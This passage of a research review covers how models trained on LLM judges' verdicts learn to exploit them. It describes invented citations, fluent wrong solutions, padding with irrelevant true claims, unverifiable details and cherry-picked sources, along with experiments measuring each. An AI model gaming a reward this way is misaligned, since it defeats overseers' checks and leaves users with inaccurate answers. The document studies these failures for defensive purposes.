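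Suppose the model trains on this judge's verdicts and writes eight answers per question. On a question it can't answer, the chance that at least one of the eight has an invented citation is 1 − (39/40)⁸, or 18%. That answer gets a reward and the others usually get nothing, so training makes invented citations more likely. If the model comes to invent one on all 400 questions it can't answer, the judge accepts every answer. The average reward rises from 0.61 to 1, but the model still gets 600 questions right. The judge hasn't changed, but its accuracy is now 60% and its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

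Training on the verdicts can also make the model less accurate. Let *p* be the share of answers that the judge accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the judge accepts every right answer, the share of all answers that are right is *p*(1 − *q*). At the start, *p* is 0.61 and *q* is 0.016, so 60% of answers are right. If the model begins to use invented citations on questions it used to get right, *p* might rise to 0.95 and *q* to 0.45, which would leave 52% of answers right.

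In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) used a simplified mathematical model of this training process to prove that reward rises while correctness falls if, at some point, the loss from a growing *q* outweighs the gain from a growing *p*. They also proved that nobody can detect the problem from the training record alone, even with every answer, verdict and model parameter, because the record would look the same if all the accepted answers were right. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge doesn't help, but independently checking some of the accepted answers does. In a test with a language model, a correction based on such checks reversed the fall in correctness.

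Exploitation is therefore easiest to study on tasks where answers can be checked exactly but the model trains on a less reliable signal. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses explanations of access rules that are written as code, so a program can give every training answer an exact score to compare with an imperfect judge's score.

### Does a better judge hold out longer?

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used school mathematics problems with known answers. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the verdicts of eight judges, in 12 pairings of model and judge. The judges saw each problem and solution but no reference answer. Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers. The table shows six of the pairings.

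| Judge | Trained model | Wrong answers accepted, before → late in training | Trained model's accuracy, before → after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 56% → 98% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 55% → 99% | 61% → 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |

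Accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 points in any pairing. When Wang used the answer key as the reward instead of the judges' verdicts, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judges had limited its improvement. The smaller model had no clear gain even with the answer key.

The models wrote fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes, not strange strings of text that confused the judges. In a problem about how many pictures three people drew, one solution added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A calculator would have caught the error, but the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution.

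Wang's results don't support the theory that the pace of exploitation depends on the capability gap between the judge and the trained model. The 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of the 0.5B model than the 7-billion-parameter judge was of the 1.5B model, so exploitation should have been no faster with the first pair. But the 3B judge went halfway from its initial error rate to accepting every wrong answer in only about 26 steps, while the 7B judge took about 90. Exploitation tended to go further in the end when the judge's AUC before training was lower (a correlation of −0.69). With only 12 pairings, though, Wang couldn't separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap.

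The study also provides little evidence about weak overseers. Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than the model it trained, and it could solve about as many of the problems as that model (58.5% against 61%). Wang cites a 2026 study in which Zachary Kenton and colleagues trained a model against a weaker judge. They found that making the judge even weaker sped up the exploitation.

### What the trained model takes from its judge

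Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 training runs to test whether a knowledgeable judge passes some of its knowledge to a model trained on its verdicts. Their models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. The graders included an answer key, five open judges of roughly the models' size and the far stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5.

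Training on verdicts about single answers had little effect on other questions. On the training questions, judges accepted wrong answers from the models they had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. Correct verdicts didn't carry over much either, and the graders' knowledge led to only about one extra corrected answer per hundred new questions. Models trained with the answer key or with Sonnet chose which questions to answer about as well as the untrained model did when it wrote 32 answers to each question and abstained if they disagreed.

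When a judge rejected most of Llama's correct answers to one kind of question, Llama did learn to refuse other questions of that kind. The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, and Llama got 12 of them right. One judge, Qwen3.5-9B, rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training on Qwen's verdicts, Llama refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously named correctly, none of which were in the training questions. It still named nearly all the capitals of present-day states.

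At its default threshold, the judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models didn't learn to abstain, so Yue and Vance tried stricter thresholds. At the strictest, the judge accepted only answers it gave more than a 98% chance of being right. This excluded answers it hadn't rated as wrong, such as "Rome" for the capital of the Roman Republic, which it gave a 96% chance.

| Reward used to train Llama | Score on new questions | Known former-state capitals refused |
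|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with the reference answer | 85.9 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, default threshold | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting half of the answers | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 35% of the answers | 69.0 | 98% |
| Llama's own most common answer | 82.9 | 11% |

A score of 100 means every answer is right, and "I don't know" counts as 50. With the reference answer, the judge could reject wrong answers without rejecting right ones it slightly doubted. The evidence helped more by keeping the model from learning a bad lesson than by teaching it new facts.

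To check the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on the 12 training answers. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused to name 5% of the former-state capitals when all 12 verdicts were "right" and 90% when all were "wrong". When the team blocked the words "I don't know", Llama named about 95% of the capitals it had refused, so the training hadn't erased them. A majority vote of five judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. Overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal the problem, since models trained with equally strict random rejections refused about as many known answers in total.

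These results also show that a trained model is likely to exploit a judge's error widely if the same error works on many questions. An invented citation can be added to any answer, while a false fact that the judge accepts on one question is of no use on the next. In all eight runs with a grader that rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions too. The experiments cover only short answers, and a penalty kept the models close to their original behaviour. Without the penalty, the models changed far more of their answers, and in two runs with a lenient judge Llama's accuracy fell by half.

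### Revising in response to a judge that can't see the requirements

A judge's criticism can do damage even without training. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers once in response to a judge's comments. The answers had to meet requirements such as a length limit or certain keywords, and a program checked each of the 1,664 requirements before and after the revision.

| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met afterwards |
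|---|---|
| Comments from a judge that saw only the answer | 70% |
| "Revise", with no comments | 87% |
| Comments from a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| A perfect list of the unmet requirements | 90% |

The model met 84% of the requirements before revising. With comments from the judge that saw only the answer, without the instructions, it fixed 90 unmet requirements but broke 331 that it had already met. When told only to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The damage from that judge's comments also accumulated over repeated revisions. On a subset of 300 answers, three rounds lowered the share of requirements met from 85% to 68%.

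The experiments tested revision rather than training, so the model itself didn't change between tasks. The judge also had less information than most closed-book judges, which at least see the user's request. When Kumar and colleagues ran another test that showed the judge the request but left out the requirements, as if they were in separate instructions from the developer, the share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. The experiments varied what the judge saw but not how capable it was relative to the model.

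On short factual questions, the judge saw the question and lacked only the supporting passage. Revising with its comments lowered the share of correct answers from 77% to 73%, but revising without comments lowered it to 74%, so most of the loss may have come from revision itself. Even a judge with the passage didn't reliably help. Comments from Gemini 2.5 Flash added about 1 percentage point, while those from Claude Haiku 4.5 added about 16.

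### Rewards that check the evidence

Themis, the tool-using reward model from 2023, gained little from search. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a similar judge specifically to search. The judge is built on Qwen2.5-7B. It compares two long answers and can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical abstracts before choosing one.

Reinforcement learning taught the judge when to search. It received a reward for a correct choice and a bonus for using the right tool, but only when the choice was correct. When the team gave the bonus even for wrong choices, the judge learned to search far too much. With no bonus, it stopped searching and guessed.

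Hu and colleagues trained OpenReward on 27,000 pairs of answers. A language model wrote both answers in each pair, one with a relevant document and one without, and the researchers treated the one written with the document as better. On new pairs made in the same way, OpenReward chose the answer written with the document 91.3% of the time. A rival judge trained on the same pairs without tools scored 68.0%, and GPT-4o scored 54.1% without tools and 62.8% with them. The 91.3% may overstate OpenReward's ability to check facts, since answers written with a document may also have a recognisable style. On two existing benchmarks, OpenReward averaged 78.5%, about the same as the best rival without tools (78.1%).

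Training on OpenReward's verdicts improved models modestly. Hu and colleagues used OpenReward to choose among several existing answers, then trained two models to prefer its choices. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on three question sets rose from 45.9% to 48.0%, compared with 47.1% when the rival judge picked the answers. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 37.6% to 39.0%. Because the answers existed before training began, training could not reward new answers that exploited OpenReward's weaknesses.

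Two other projects did use evidence while the model was training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward based on web searches. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model splits each answer into claims and checks them against Google results. If *F* of the *T* claims have support, the reward is

*F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μ* · [1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0].

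The three parts reward accuracy, detail and relevance, and *λ* and *μ* are the weights on detail and relevance. In the main version, which gave detail no separate weight, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1% across six test sets. Supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, and unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule. A judge reads the whole answer alongside passages from saved web pages. The answer earns a reward of 1 if nothing in it contradicts the passages and 0 otherwise. The table compares this reward with others for Qwen3-8B.

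| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Score for general helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality, judged without search | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of claims with support | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| No contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training on overall quality made long answers less accurate, though that judge rated something different as well as having no evidence. With the no-contradictions rule, the model mostly left out claims it had been getting wrong. The number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed (8.8 to 8.6).

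The model learned to abstain on short questions. On PopQA, it declined 55% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22% to 40%. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell slightly, from about 20% to 18%. When the team told the model to guess, it was as accurate as before training, so it hadn't lost any knowledge.

In both projects, the judge was much larger than the model it trained, with 70 billion parameters against 8 billion in one and 32 billion against 4 or 8 billion in the other. The results show that evidence can make a useful reward, but not that it lets a weaker judge train a stronger model.

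The gains may also be hard to reproduce. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five methods for making models more factual, including the one with the three-part reward. None improved substantially on the untrained model across a common set of tests. But they ran the three-part method for only a tenth of the original training steps, so their result doesn't refute the original one. They didn't test the no-contradictions rule.

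### What evidence leaves open to exploitation

A model can raise the share of supported claims in its answer by adding safe ones. The accuracy part of the three-part reward divides the number of supported claims by one more than the total number of claims, so an answer with six supported claims out of ten scores 6/11, or 0.55. If the model adds ten true but irrelevant statements, the score rises to 16/21, or 0.76, though the four unsupported claims remain.

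In early experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model asked who Leon Wildes was said he was an immigration lawyer and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. When they rewarded only accuracy and detail, 74.5% of the trained model's claims were supported, but a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. Adding a reward for relevance, as in the main version, raised that preference rate to 54.4%, though a smaller share of claims was supported.

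The reward has to give relevance enough weight, though. Amatya and colleagues found that the reward still rose with the number of irrelevant true claims, because the accuracy part outweighed the relevance part. Such claims appeared in 36% of the biographies from their version of the model, a rate no higher than with the other methods that gave long answers. Their run therefore shows that the reward favours padding, but not that it caused more of it. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes crediting a part of an answer only if it is both correct and necessary.

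Claims that nobody can check are a harder problem. Suppose a model says that Acme's founder disliked travelling, and no page says whether this is true. The no-contradictions rule lets it pass, so a model could learn to invent details on obscure subjects. A rule that requires support would reject it, along with true claims that the search failed to confirm. In a check by Amatya and colleagues, two people labelled 300 claims. On the claims where they agreed, the automatic checker was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained on those rejections may learn to avoid true statements that are hard to look up, as Llama learned to avoid former capitals.

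Vague answers can satisfy either rule. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that models rewarded for the share of supported claims tended to make broad, trivially true statements. Under the no-contradictions rule, the model gave very short, uninformative answers when the penalty for drifting from its original behaviour was weak. Tripling the penalty prevented this, but penalising drift also limits how much the model can improve.

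### The cost of searching during training

Checking evidence during training takes a lot of work because the judge must check every attempt. Yue and Vance used 32 questions per training step and eight answers per question, which required 256 verdicts per step and 30,720 over a 120-step run. The table estimates how many searches a step of that size would need under different methods.

| How the judge gets evidence | Searches during each step | Searches before training |
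|---|---|---|
| One search per claim, with 46 claims per answer | about 11,800 | None |
| One search per answer | 256 | None |
| Web pages saved for each question | None | One per question |
| A list of required facts for each question | None | Usually several per question |

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, who used live search, found that Llama's long answers averaged 46 claims before training. They cut the time to check an answer from two minutes to less than five seconds by running the checking steps in parallel. The judge needed 32 high-end graphics processors, on top of the 40 that trained and ran the model. SAFE's developers put its cost at $0.19 per response, while Zhao and colleagues measured $0.49. At those prices, checking 256 answers in one training step would cost about $50 to $125, and a run of 120 steps would cost about $6,000 to $15,000.

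Chen, Asai and colleagues saved up to ten web pages per question in advance to avoid live searches. Their judge reads each answer once instead of checking it claim by claim. On eight processors, these two changes let it process two to four times as many answers as claim-by-claim checking.

A list of required facts makes each verdict even simpler because, as with other reference answers, most of the difficult work is done before the small judge starts checking answers. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, search repeatedly for each question until they find nothing new, then turn the results into short facts that a good answer should contain. A judge with only 4 billion parameters can then check answers against the list about as well as a model with more than 200 billion. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*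 (2025) also prepares a checklist before training and adds a penalty for length.

However, saved evidence covers only what someone thought to look for. Chen, Asai and colleagues found their pages by searching with an existing answer to each question. If the trained model gives a different answer, the pages may contain nothing about it, and it will then pass the no-contradictions rule. This would matter most for a model with knowledge its overseers lack, because the saved pages would cover neither its best answers nor its most original mistakes.

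A model can't alter pages that the team saved before training, but it can influence which passages the judge reads, because the system picks those most similar to the question and the model's answer. With live search, the model's claims also shape the queries, and an unusual phrase can lead to unreliable pages, as it did for people who searched for "engineered famine".

A model that chooses its own citations has much more influence. If one answer in 40 happened to quote a one-sided set of real studies that convinced the judge, training would reinforce that choice just as it reinforced the invented citation. Nakano and colleagues expected this kind of cherry-picking from WebGPT. None of the experiments described here that used evidence-based rewards let the trained model select its own sources or publish pages that the judge might later find.
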